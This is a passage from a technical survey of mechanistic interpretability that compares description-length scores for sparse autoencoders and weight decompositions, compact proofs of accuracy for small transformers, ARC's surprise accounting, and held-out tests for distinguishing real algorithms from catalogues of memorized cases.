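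Both theories get every sentence right, so the second term is zero. If one sentence were an idiom with an irregular meaning, we could keep the combining theory and add a correction of about 13 bits to identify the sentence and give its meaning. If a theory needs a correction for every sentence, the theory and its corrections together are longer than the list.

*Prequential* coding doesn't encode the model, so nobody has to decide how to write it down. The sender and the receiver train identical learners on the data sent so far, and each new item takes more bits the worse the learners predicted it. A learner that only memorizes has no prediction for an unseen sentence, so every sentence takes the full 6.6 bits. One that combines names and predicates needs no bits for "Harry is happy" once it has seen "Harry is sad" and "John is happy". Memorization therefore makes the code longer. However,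 this method measures a learning procedure, so applying it to a finished explanation would mean fitting the explanation again from the beginning.

### A sparse autoencoder as a code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the two-part code to SAEs. They imagine someone who wants to send a network's activations to a friend, to within some tolerance. The sender transmits the active features and their strengths for each input, together with the SAE's decoder, which turns features back into activations. If an input has $L_0$ active features from a dictionary of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, the features for that input take at most about

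$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. The $\log_2 D$ says which feature is active.

Unlike sparsity, this formula accounts for dictionary size, but the effect is small. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active feature. For an SAE with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, doubling the dictionary leaves the total number of bits about the same if it lowers the L0 from 65 to 62.

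Those are the settings of a publicly available SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared this SAE, which takes 1,405 bits per token, with two extremes. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. The other extreme is a catalogue with a dictionary entry for each input and one active feature at a time, for which they give 13,993 bits.

The last figure, 13,993, seems to be a mistake. $D$ is the number of possible sequences of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, so $\log_2 D$ is about 1,999. The figure is 7 times that, but the formula adds 7, which gives 2,006. With this correction, the SAE is still the shortest of the three, but the catalogue moves from last place to second.

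A larger problem is that a catalogue only needs entries for the inputs in the dataset, not for every possible sequence. If the dataset has 300 million tokens, choosing an entry takes 28 bits and recording its strength takes another 7, for a total of 35. By this count, the SAE needs 40 times as many bits as the catalogue.

### Charging for the dictionary

Ayonrinde and colleagues include the decoder in their definition of description length but leave it out of these sums, because its size stays fixed as the dataset grows and so becomes negligible with enough data. That is true of an SAE with 25,000 features, but not of a catalogue that gains an entry with every token.

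Suppose each dictionary entry is 768 numbers at 7 bits each, or 5,376 bits. Averaged over 300 million tokens, the SAE's whole dictionary adds less than half a bit per token, while the catalogue's adds 5,376 bits.

| Description | Bits per token for features or activations | Bits per token for the dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 features | 1,405 | 0.4 | 1,405 |
| Activations sent directly | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |
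| One entry per token | 35 | 5,376 | 5,411 |

The catalogue is now slightly worse than no explanation. Even so, the SAE's count is still too low, because it omits the bits needed to correct the SAE's reconstruction error. The SAE recovers only 93% of the variance in the activations, whereas the other two are exact apart from rounding.

The result also depends on the amount of data. With fewer than about 34,000 tokens, the catalogue has the shorter description because the SAE's dictionary is so large relative to the data. A researcher who has explained a few hundred prompts therefore can't expect to detect a catalogue by its description length. A more informative test is to add data of the same kind and see whether the dictionary has to grow to keep the error constant.

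Leaving the dictionary out remains common. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) counts only the active features and treats the SAE's parameters as shared infrastructure. An exception is *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026), which adds a cost for each feature in use. If $r_{ki}$ is the strength of feature $k$ on input $i$, the training objective is

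$$\text{reconstruction error} + \lambda_1 \sum_{k,i} |r_{ki}| + \sum_k \max_i |r_{ki}|.$$

The last term penalizes each feature once, for its highest strength on any input. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and every active feature has strength 1. A catalogue has 1,000 features, each used once, while a reusable dictionary has 50 features, with three active per input. If both reconstruct the data equally well and $\lambda_1$, the weight on activity, is 0.1, the last two terms add up to 1,100 for the catalogue and 350 for the reusable dictionary. Without the last term, the catalogue would have the lower total, 100 compared with 300. The catalogue also has the lower total if $\lambda_1$ is 1, at 2,000 compared with 3,050, so the last term favors the reusable dictionary only if it is large enough relative to the penalty on activity. The paper applies the method to compressing visual representations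 in vision-language models.

### Digits, strokes and fragments

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their approach on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities, all with about the same reconstruction error on test images. They then rounded the feature strengths to roughly 5 bits, which hardly changed the error, and computed the average number of bits needed to send an image's features.

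Wide SAEs with few active features learned nearly whole digits that resembled particular images in the dataset. Narrow SAEs with many active features learned small fragments or, at the dense end, diffuse patterns that were hard to interpret. The SAEs between these extremes gave the shortest descriptions, and their features looked like pen strokes. Unlike a memorized 7, a stroke can be reused across several digits, so in this case the decomposition that needed the fewest bits was probably also the one a person would have chosen.

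It did so without counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which is surprising given the 35-bit catalogue for GPT-2. The difference is probably that it used test images. A dictionary of training images has no entry for a new digit, so an SAE that has memorized them must either leave a large error or combine several entries. Requiring the same accuracy on unseen images therefore penalizes catalogues even when the bit count doesn't, and the GPT-2 calculation had no such requirement.

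The experiment is small, and the method takes a lot of compute because it trains many SAEs and then chooses among them. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that future work could add the bit count to the training loss. They also noticed that description length began to rise at about the same dictionary width as the number of dead features, which are not active on any input, though they didn't test this systematically. If this holds elsewhere, a growing number of dead features would be an easy-to-measure sign that a dictionary is too wide.

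### When splitting a feature saves bits

Feature splitting, taken far enough, replaces general features with a list of specific cases. Some splits capture a real distinction, but others waste space, as when an SAE learns dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse a case in which an input may have property $A$, property $B$ or both. One SAE has a feature for each property, and both features are active when an input has both properties. A second SAE has three features that are never active together: one for $A$ alone, one for $B$ alone and one for the combination. The two SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well, but the second always has the lower L0.

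Its description length isn't always lower. A feature that is active with probability $p$ takes on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input to report as on or off. Let $A$ and $B$ each occur on 10% of inputs. The table compares the SAEs for two different rates of co-occurrence.

| Inputs with both properties | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
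|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

When the two properties occur together in 1% of cases, they are independent, and adding a combined feature lengthens the description even though it lowers the L0. At 8%, each property nearly always occurs with the other, so the combined feature saves bits. Training for sparsity would add the combined feature in every case, whereas minimizing bits would add it only above the break-even point of about 2.5%.

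Optimizing for sparsity and optimizing for description length also give different results when concepts form a hierarchy. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. A conventional SAE would learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird", with an L0 of 0.20 and a description length of 0.938 bits per input. Another SAE could have an "animal" feature and a "bird" feature that the sender reports only when "animal" is active. This lowers the description length to 0.922 bits but raises the L0 to 0.30, so training for sparsity would never favour it.

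### Activations, weights or behaviour

All these counts measure the bits needed to describe a layer's activations, but a receiver who has the network can compute the activations from the text. A token from GPT-2's vocabulary takes at most 15.6 bits. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, which at 16 bits each add 6.6 bits per token when spread over 300 million tokens. Sending the text and the weights therefore takes about 22 bits per token and lets the receiver reproduce every activation in every layer exactly, while the SAE takes 1,405 bits per token to approximate one layer.

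If any code is allowed, the network itself is a much shorter description than the SAE, but it explains nothing. Description length favours SAEs only among descriptions that are sums of parts that can be read separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this restriction independent additivity and defend it on the grounds that people can't keep track of interactions among features. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs that could interact.

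An SAE doesn't shorten the description of the network's weights either. The encoder and decoder of the GPT-2 SAE have about 38 million weights, while one layer of the network has about 7 million. People who see SAEs as compression reply that we should be describing the network together with a dataset. A network with features in superposition can carry out different computations on different inputs, so a full description has to cover what happens on each input. If every input has its own feature, each new input adds a whole entry to that description, but if the parts are reusable, a new input that combines familiar parts adds only a short list of which ones were active.

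This reply also answers the objection that training a smaller network to perform equally well could give a shorter description. The smaller network would presumably fit the same computations into fewer weights, and the description of what it does on each input would be just as long.

Sceptics answer that the argument depends on what counts as a part, when a part is active and which ways of compressing the list are allowed. For example, one could write the network as a circuit of additions and multiplications and count the connections. SAE features might score well if they had few connections to one another, but they might also score worse than the original neurons. Nobody has settled which measure is right, and the choice can determine the result. One proposal is to count the length of a formal proof about the network's behaviour, because the rules of proof are fixed in advance.

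### Counting the weights used on each input

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, chose to describe the weights. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits all of a network's weights into components that add up to the original. On a given input only a few components should matter, and the description consists of those few. If there are $C$ components, the length for one input is

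$$\sum_{\text{active } c} \left( \log_2 C + \alpha\, r_c \right),$$

where $r_c$ is the component's rank, a measure of how many simple pieces its weight matrices contain, and $\alpha$ is the number of bits for each piece.

The formula gives a rule for when to merge two simple pieces. Merging avoids having to name both pieces when both are active, but it includes both even when only one matters. With 10,000 components and $\alpha = 7$, merging two equally common pieces saves bits if each is active in more than 51% of the cases where the other is. With $\alpha = 70$, the threshold is 91%. If $\alpha$ is 0, everything merges into one component, which is the original network. Braun and colleagues therefore treat $\alpha$ as a setting for the resolution of the decomposition. Someone has to choose $\alpha$ before minimizing description length can determine how finely to split a network.

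They used a trainable approximation to the formula to recover, with small errors, the known mechanisms of three toy networks. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a successor method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into rank-one subcomponents, the simplest pieces a matrix can have. About 10,000 of these were in use, and an average of 205 were active per token.

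A rank-one piece can still combine two unrelated computations, and Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions. They therefore added a penalty on how often a subcomponent is active. In simplified form, a subcomponent active on $s$ of $N$ tokens contributes

$$\frac{s}{N} \log_2 (1 + s).$$

The motivation is that small errors in a frequently active subcomponent affect more outputs, so its weights need more bits of precision. They say they found the exact form largely by trial and error.

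With 1,024 tokens, a subcomponent active on half of them adds 4.5 to the penalty. Two subcomponents that are each active on a quarter of the tokens add 4.0 in total, so splitting the subcomponent in two lowers the penalty. Splitting it into 512 subcomponents, each active on one token, would lower it to 0.5. The penalty on its own would therefore favour a list of memorized cases, even though it comes from an argument about description length.

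Another part of the training prevents this by requiring that the output stay intact when any combination of inactive subcomponents is removed. Narrow duplicates of a general mechanism fail this requirement because, when several of them are left on together, their effects add up and distort the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues checked for splitting by varying the number of available subcomponents from half to four times that of their main run. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted with a different threshold from the one that gave 10,000), and sparsity and accuracy stayed about the same. In per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for the same model, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary, from 4,000 to 32,000, and a geometric comparison confirmed that the features were splitting. This is good evidence that extra capacity doesn't turn the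 weight decomposition into a catalogue, but it doesn't establish that the 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents are the model's own mechanisms.

They also used an explicit bit count to group subcomponents into larger components, which is probably the closest anyone has come to a description-length test on a language model. But they rarely used the groups in their analyses and didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully. The count also leaves out the bits for the dictionary, on the grounds that it only has to be described once and those bits become negligible with enough data. This is the same assumption that let the GPT-2 catalogue win.

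Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation that turns one set of activations into the next, but they don't think they have found the right thing to measure. Their method gives short descriptions of the weights that matter on an input, while SAEs give short descriptions of activations. They regard the weights as a stand-in for the computation and know of no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

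Other description-length tests on language models use probes, which are small models trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed counting the bits needed to send the property's labels to someone who has the activations, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses probes of this kind. A short code shows that the property is easy to read from the activations, but not whether the network uses the property or whether an explanation of the network is a catalogue.

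### How much depends on the code

The feature-splitting example relied on sending each feature separately. A code that sends one of four messages (neither property, $A$ alone, $B$ alone or both) takes 0.938 bits when 1% of inputs have both properties and 0.680 bits when 8% do. Both SAEs give the same figures because their features carry the same information, so splitting adds only the bits needed for an extra dictionary entry. The separate code may still be the better choice because people read features one at a time, but that reason is unrelated to compression.

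Even the 1,405 bits for GPT-2 are more than necessary, because the formula counts the bits needed to list 65 features in a particular order, and the order carries no information. Sending them as an unordered set takes about 1,100 bits.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) shows that an evaluator can reach a different verdict on the same activations by indexing blocks of features instead of only single features. The paper compares SAEs for vision models with dictionaries whose features come in blocks that switch on together. Suppose there are 1,000 blocks of four features and eight blocks are active. Naming the 32 active features individually takes 265 bits, while naming the eight blocks takes 64. By this kind of count, blocks of two to four features gave the shortest descriptions, shorter than those of ordinary SAEs.

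Researchers have not agreed on how to count feature strengths either. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) sums them, so a feature at strength 4 adds four times as much to the total as one at strength 1, whereas a count of active features treats the two equally. Blier and Ollivier found in 2018 that estimating a model's description length by fitting a probability distribution over its parameters often gives a much longer result than prequential coding.

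In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) accept that choosing a code means favoring some kinds of explanation over others. An explanation with probability $P$ gets a code of length $-\log_2 P$, so giving some kinds of explanation shorter codes amounts to treating them as more probable. They propose giving the shortest codes to the forms that people find easiest to interpret. They prove that compressing a network's description also shortens the explanation, as long as descriptions that are harder for the reader have longer codes. Their proof doesn't supply such a code, and they note that a concise description may be hard to understand.

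We can learn little from a single bit count by itself. A comparison between two explanations is more convincing if it uses the same code, data and error for both, counts the bits for both dictionaries, and gives the same result under several reasonable codes.

### False short descriptions and true long ones

Including the dictionary's bits in the total makes catalogues of memorized cases longer, but it doesn't rule out an invented algorithm. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that can do several tasks. Someone trains a separate set of weights for each task without looking at how the original network works. These sets become the components, along with one more that equals the original weights minus all the others. The components then add up to the original weights, and for each task a single component reproduces the network's output. The description is short even with the dictionary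 included, because there are few tasks, yet the components may have nothing to do with the network's mechanisms.

The original two-part code does not prevent this, since its second term only measures how well the model accounts for the data. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require each explanation to be faithful. The explanation of each part must be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part computes, within a chosen tolerance, and they compare the lengths of only the explanations that meet this condition. This is possible because the network's weights are fully known, unlike the process behind most scientific data. The condition does not settle whether the network has been divided into the right parts.

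The opposite case is a network that memorizes. Suppose the 1,500 athletes in Google DeepMind's study play three equally common sports, and nothing about a name helps to predict the sport. Specifying their sports takes 1.58 bits per athlete, or about 2,400 bits, and no algorithm can do it in substantially fewer. A much shorter explanation would get many of the athletes wrong.

Gauderis and colleagues suggest that failing to find any compression indicates that the network's parts have no simpler interpretation, but the strength of that inference depends on how good the search was. Someone who had never thought of separating names from predicates would also fail to compress the list of a hundred sentences, and there is no general procedure for proving that a description is the shortest possible. A failed search therefore doesn't establish that a catalogue is necessary, though finding a much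 shorter explanation that is equally accurate does show that it isn't.

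## Using proof length to measure what an explanation explains

An explanation's length in bits depends on the chosen encoding, and a network's own weights can be a shorter description than any explanation of them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead count the computation needed to check a proof built from the explanation. Anyone checking the proof already has the weights, so they add nothing to the count.

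### From an explanation to a guarantee

Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument about the program. The program $C$ reads a network's weights and outputs a number. The argument shows that, for every network of the given design,

$$C(\text{weights}) \le \text{accuracy}.$$

Running the program on one network therefore gives a guaranteed lower bound on that network's accuracy. The argument is short compared with the run, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of operations in the run. They also measure the bound's tightness by dividing the bound by the true accuracy.

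The explanation gives the program shortcuts. If it implies that the network treats certain inputs alike, the program can check one and skip the rest. But the inequality has to hold even for networks the explanation misdescribes, so the program has to calculate from the weights how far the real network could depart from the explanation, and lower the bound accordingly.

Two proofs about a network's accuracy need no explanation of how the network works. One states that the accuracy is at least 0%, which requires no computation and is true of every network. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous*. The other, a brute-force proof, runs the network on every possible input and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the proof is just a list of individual cases. A good explanation should give a useful bound with much less computation than brute force.

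### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers with one attention head and no MLP layer. Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest, so there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The researchers trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy over all inputs.

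The attention head gives each of the four numbers a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the output is usually the largest number. In a hard case such as 50, 49, 49, 49, the weights are in the ratio 3.4 : 1 : 1 : 1, so 50 gets about 53% of the total. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers has a small effect, as does a direct path from the last number to the output that bypasses the head.

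Each part of this account removes cases to check. Because the head's output is a weighted average, a mixture of small numbers can't push the network further towards a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. If the network is right on 10, 50, 10, 20 and on 30, 50, 30, 20, along with a few similar inputs, it must also be right on 10, 50, 30, 20. So the program only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, and there are fewer than $64^3$, or 262,144, of these. Order hardly matters, so the program assumes the worst order for each combination instead of trying every order. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

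The head's weights also hardly depend on the last number, and they fall quickly as a number gets further below the largest. The sub-cubic proof uses this to treat all numbers well below the largest as one group. It assumes the most harmful member of the group is present, which leaves roughly $64^2$, or 4,096, pairs of largest and last number to check. If the network could fail with that member, the proof counts the whole group as wrong, although the network may be right on most of it.

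| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, simpler version | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 | $2^{13}$ |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Most of the saving comes from calculating each network path's contribution once and reusing the results, and only a small part comes from having fewer cases. The sub-cubic proof is another 16 times shorter, but its bound is 25 points lower.

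The two sub-cubic versions are equally long, but the better one uses knowledge of which quantities matter to which part of the network. Suppose the correct answer's lead is the sum of two terms. When the largest number is 30, the terms are 10 and 0, and when it is 40, they are 0 and 10. The lead is 10 in both cases, but a program that finds the lowest value of each term separately and adds them gets 0. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this loss by moving the average effect of the quantity that both terms share into one term.

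The difference in computation between the proofs grows with the length of the input. For finding the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes about $2^{29}$ operations, only 16 times as many as for four numbers. It runs in under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average.

### What the proof leaves unexplained

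The last column of the table measures *unexplained dimensionality*, the number of values still left to look up if the explanation's structure is correct. Brute force leaves 64 output scores for each of $64^4$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ values. The cubic proof leaves three 64 by 64 tables, for attention, copying and the direct path, and two 64 by 4 tables for the effects of position, which total 12,800 values, or about $2^{14}$. Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values unexplained. They couldn't shorten the part that deals with copying, which they connect to not understanding how the weights copy.

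A proof also tests the unexplained parts of a model more strictly than an ordinary ablation does. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of position on attention to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so that effect looks irrelevant. But this ablation only measures what happens on average. A proof has to rule out harm on each input that it counts as correct, so it assumes the unexplained parts take the most damaging values that the weights allow. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*. If the proven lower bound on accuracy stays high even then, accuracy can't depend much on the unexplained parts.

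### Adding on a clock face

In modular addition, a network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. If $p = 59$, then 40 + 30 gives 11. The catalogue explanation is a table of all $59^2 = 3{,}481$ pairs. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer used trigonometry instead. It represented each input as sines and cosines at a few frequencies and combined them so that the score for an answer $c$ was approximately proportional to

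$$\sum_k \cos\big(\omega_k (a + b - c)\big), \qquad \omega_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

For the correct answer, $a + b - c$ is a multiple of $p$, so every cosine equals 1. One trained network uses the frequencies $k = 12, 18, 21$ and $22$. With frequency 12 alone, an answer that is wrong by 5 would score 0.994, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. With all four frequencies weighted equally, the wrong answer would total only 0.85, compared with 4 for the correct answer. The network uses the same four frequencies for all 3,481 input pairs.

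However, part of this account was still a list of cases. Researchers knew the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but they had checked the step in between by running it on every pair. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) replaced that check with an explanation, using a transformer with constant attention and a closely related trigonometric method.

They found that each of the layer's 512 neurons responds mainly to one frequency. Each neuron also has a phase $\phi$, which says how far its wave is shifted, and the phase of its output is twice the phase of its input. Apart from a scaling factor that depends on $a - b$, adding up the neurons for one frequency $\omega$ approximates an integral:

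$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega}{2}(a+b) + \phi\right)\right] \cos(\omega c + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

Each neuron contributes a thin rectangle under the curve, and the total area is the cosine that the network needs. The slope of the main part of the curve never exceeds 2, so the positions and widths of the rectangles bound the error for all values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ at once. Computing this bound takes only a single pass over the neurons, while running the layer on every pair takes about 228 million multiplications ($3{,}481 \times 512 \times 128$).

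The resulting bounds are useful but loose. For the four frequencies, Yip and colleagues proved upper bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on the relative error, where a bound of 1 would be vacuous. The true errors, which they found by brute force, were 0.03 to 0.05. They also trained 151 networks with different random seeds, and in 100 of them every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. The integral was a close approximation for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks. For those frequencies, the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound.

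### Comparing rival explanations

Proofs can also help choose between explanations that disagree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two contradictory explanations of networks that combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the networks multiply matrices representing the permutations. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that move object 1 to place 2.

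*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied the same kind of network and found structure that both accounts had missed. Groups of neurons use a small set of vectors, and each permutation only shuffles the vectors within the set. In the main example, the set has five evenly spaced vectors, and the network needs neurons for every pair. If a network has exactly this structure, the correct answer leads by the same margin on every input, so for permutations of five objects, checking one input covers all 14,400.

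To turn an explanation into a proof, Wu and colleagues built an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. They calculated how far the correct answer leads in the idealized network and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones at most. The real network must be right wherever the lead is larger than this maximum difference.

The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for all 100 trained networks. It leaves many weights undetermined, so the proof had to assume their worst-case values. The matrix explanation didn't give a useful bound either, because it treated the ReLU step as a black box. The new explanation gave a bound of nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Its proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

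In many of the networks with a bound of 0%, Wu and colleagues found specific departures from their explanation, such as missing pairs of vectors. Among the 55% of networks without these departures, the average bound was 91.7%. Both earlier descriptions were accurate but incomplete for all 100 networks, so neither would have revealed that some networks work differently from others.

### How small errors become an empty bound

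The main obstacle to extending these proofs is that worst-case errors accumulate. In the network that finds the largest of four numbers, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. One simple pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, accounts for nearly all of the product and is about 600 times stronger than the next pattern, so replacing the product with it causes little error. But calculating the full product takes a lot of computation, so Gross and colleagues also tried approximating each matrix separately. The worst-case combined error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound vacuous.

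The problem appears even in simple sums. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. Depth makes it worse. If a layer can stretch a difference by up to a factor $K$ and adds a new error of up to $\delta$, the error bound after layer $l$ is

$$\varepsilon_l = K \varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta.$$

With $K = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound exceeds 10 after ten layers. Most of the errors may cancel in practice, but we can't use that in a proof without showing why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that the cancellation often has no short explanation.

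The proofs that use the most interpretation have some of the loosest bounds, but they are also the shortest, so this doesn't mean that understanding makes bounds worse. Among proofs of the same kind, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fit the interpretation more closely.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, thinks provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks in the long run, because a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction and it is hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though there is no known reason to expect otherwise. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes estimating behaviour by assuming that parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Unlike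 a proof, such an estimate is open to revision.

ARC scores these explanations in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first term counts every feature of the network that the explanation must point out and that could have been different. The second counts whatever remains unlikely given the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs, although its wiring looks random.

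| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates are also swapped between the halves | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is a separate coincidence with one bit of surprise. An OR gate gives TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the circuit ends in one lowers the surprise of each output to $\log_2(1/0.75)$, or 0.415 bits. Describing the pattern of NOT gates adds 15 more bits to the explanation and removes barely more than that from the total surprise of the outputs. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it implies that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half. One of the halves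 is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR always gives TRUE.

Minimizing description length would instead select "always TRUE", which describes the outputs in almost no bits but doesn't explain why this circuit behaves that way. But surprise accounting still depends on a choice of code. For example, the OR gate counts as one bit only if AND and OR were the only options and equally likely.

Under this measure, a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. To judge whether a lower total is likely to exist, ARC compares the total with the amount of optimization used to select the network, also measured in bits. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks from January 2026, includes a 10-parameter network that finds the smaller of two numbers. ARC's explanation divides the possible inputs into six regions and checks each one. Its total is 40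 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons in four regions, and 22 for a close match between coefficients in the other two. This plausibly equals the amount of optimization, so ARC counts the explanation as full understanding even though it goes case by case.

Listing the regions wouldn't work for a much deeper network, because their number grows exponentially with depth and the list would soon need more bits than the weights contain. In the collection, the largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. ARC has put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but doesn't fully understand it.

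### Extending the method to language models

Researchers had to write each early proof by hand for one task and one kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general recipe based on a *crosscoder*, a trained model that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The recipe considers only the strongest feature at each neuron and treats the contributions of the other features as error. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the features' total contribution to a neuron. The errors are small enough for a useful bound on a single MLP layer, but the bound for the whole model is vacuous.

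Training the crosscoder with a penalty on these interactions raised the strongest feature's share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. This should reduce the errors in the proof, though it hasn't yet produced a useful bound for the whole model. Language also has no simple rule for the correct output, so the recipe is meant to bound the model's loss on its training data. Such a bound would not guarantee anything about other text.

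ARC has made progress on estimates instead of proofs. It can now estimate the average output of multilayer perceptrons with random weights more efficiently than by sampling inputs. Training adds structure to the weights, and ARC hasn't worked out how to describe that structure in a form its estimators can use.

### Interpreting a loose bound

A tight bound from a short proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose bound is much weaker evidence against one. A bound may be loose because the explanation is wrong or incomplete, because the network contains noise with no simple description, or because the proof assumes a worse case than necessary. Wu and colleagues accept that some of their worst-case assumptions about the coset explanation may have been too strong.

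For a small network, measuring the true error helps distinguish these possibilities. Yip and colleagues' account of the MLP layer had a true error of at most 0.05 and a guaranteed error of up to 0.70, so most of the looseness came from the proof. They hadn't found an efficient way to account for errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles. In Wu and colleagues' networks, inspecting the weights often showed that the looseness came from the explanation itself.

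Gross and colleagues regard poor bounds as a sign of gaps in understanding, whereas ARC expects them even where understanding is good. The network that finds the largest of four numbers gives ARC's view some support. ARC estimated its accuracy by roughly following the reasoning of the cubic proof, but approximated the errors instead of assuming the worst case. The estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were, so much of the looseness in those bounds seems to come from requiring certainty.

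Checking every input isn't possible for a language model, but searching for inputs that cause large errors can show how much of a loose bound reflects actual error. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated guaranteed limits on how far SAEs and transcoders depart from individual layers of GPT-2 when words in the input are replaced with synonyms. They also searched for the largest errors they could produce. Both the limits and the errors they found were larger in later layers, so the weaker guarantees there reflect a real loss of accuracy as well as looseness in the proof. Ladner and Althoff don't score the length of their proofs, and their method can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

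## Testing an explanation on inputs it was not fitted to

When a network is too large for a useful proof, researchers can still run it on inputs that nobody used to find the explanation and check whether the explanation predicts the network's output. How much they learn depends on which inputs they choose.

### From a frozen explanation to a prediction

The researcher first freezes the explanation. In a dictionary, this means fixing the feature weights, the activation thresholds, the choice of relevant features, and the description of what each feature means. If a prediction fails and the researcher then slightly changes a feature's description, the revised explanation fits that input by design and needs testing on other inputs.

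The next step is to find inputs on which a catalogue and an algorithm would disagree. This requires working out what a catalogue would predict for an input that isn't on its list, which might be nothing or the answer for the most similar listed case. Suppose someone found an explanation for addition with remainders, with $p = 59$, using only half of the 3,481 pairs. For the unused pair 40 + 30, the trigonometric explanation predicts 11. A catalogue that gives the answer for a neighbouring listed pair, such as 40 + 29, predicts 10.

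The researcher writes down both predictions, with a margin of error, before running the network, and then compares each one with the network's actual output. An explanation fails the test if it predicts the correct answer where the network makes a mistake.

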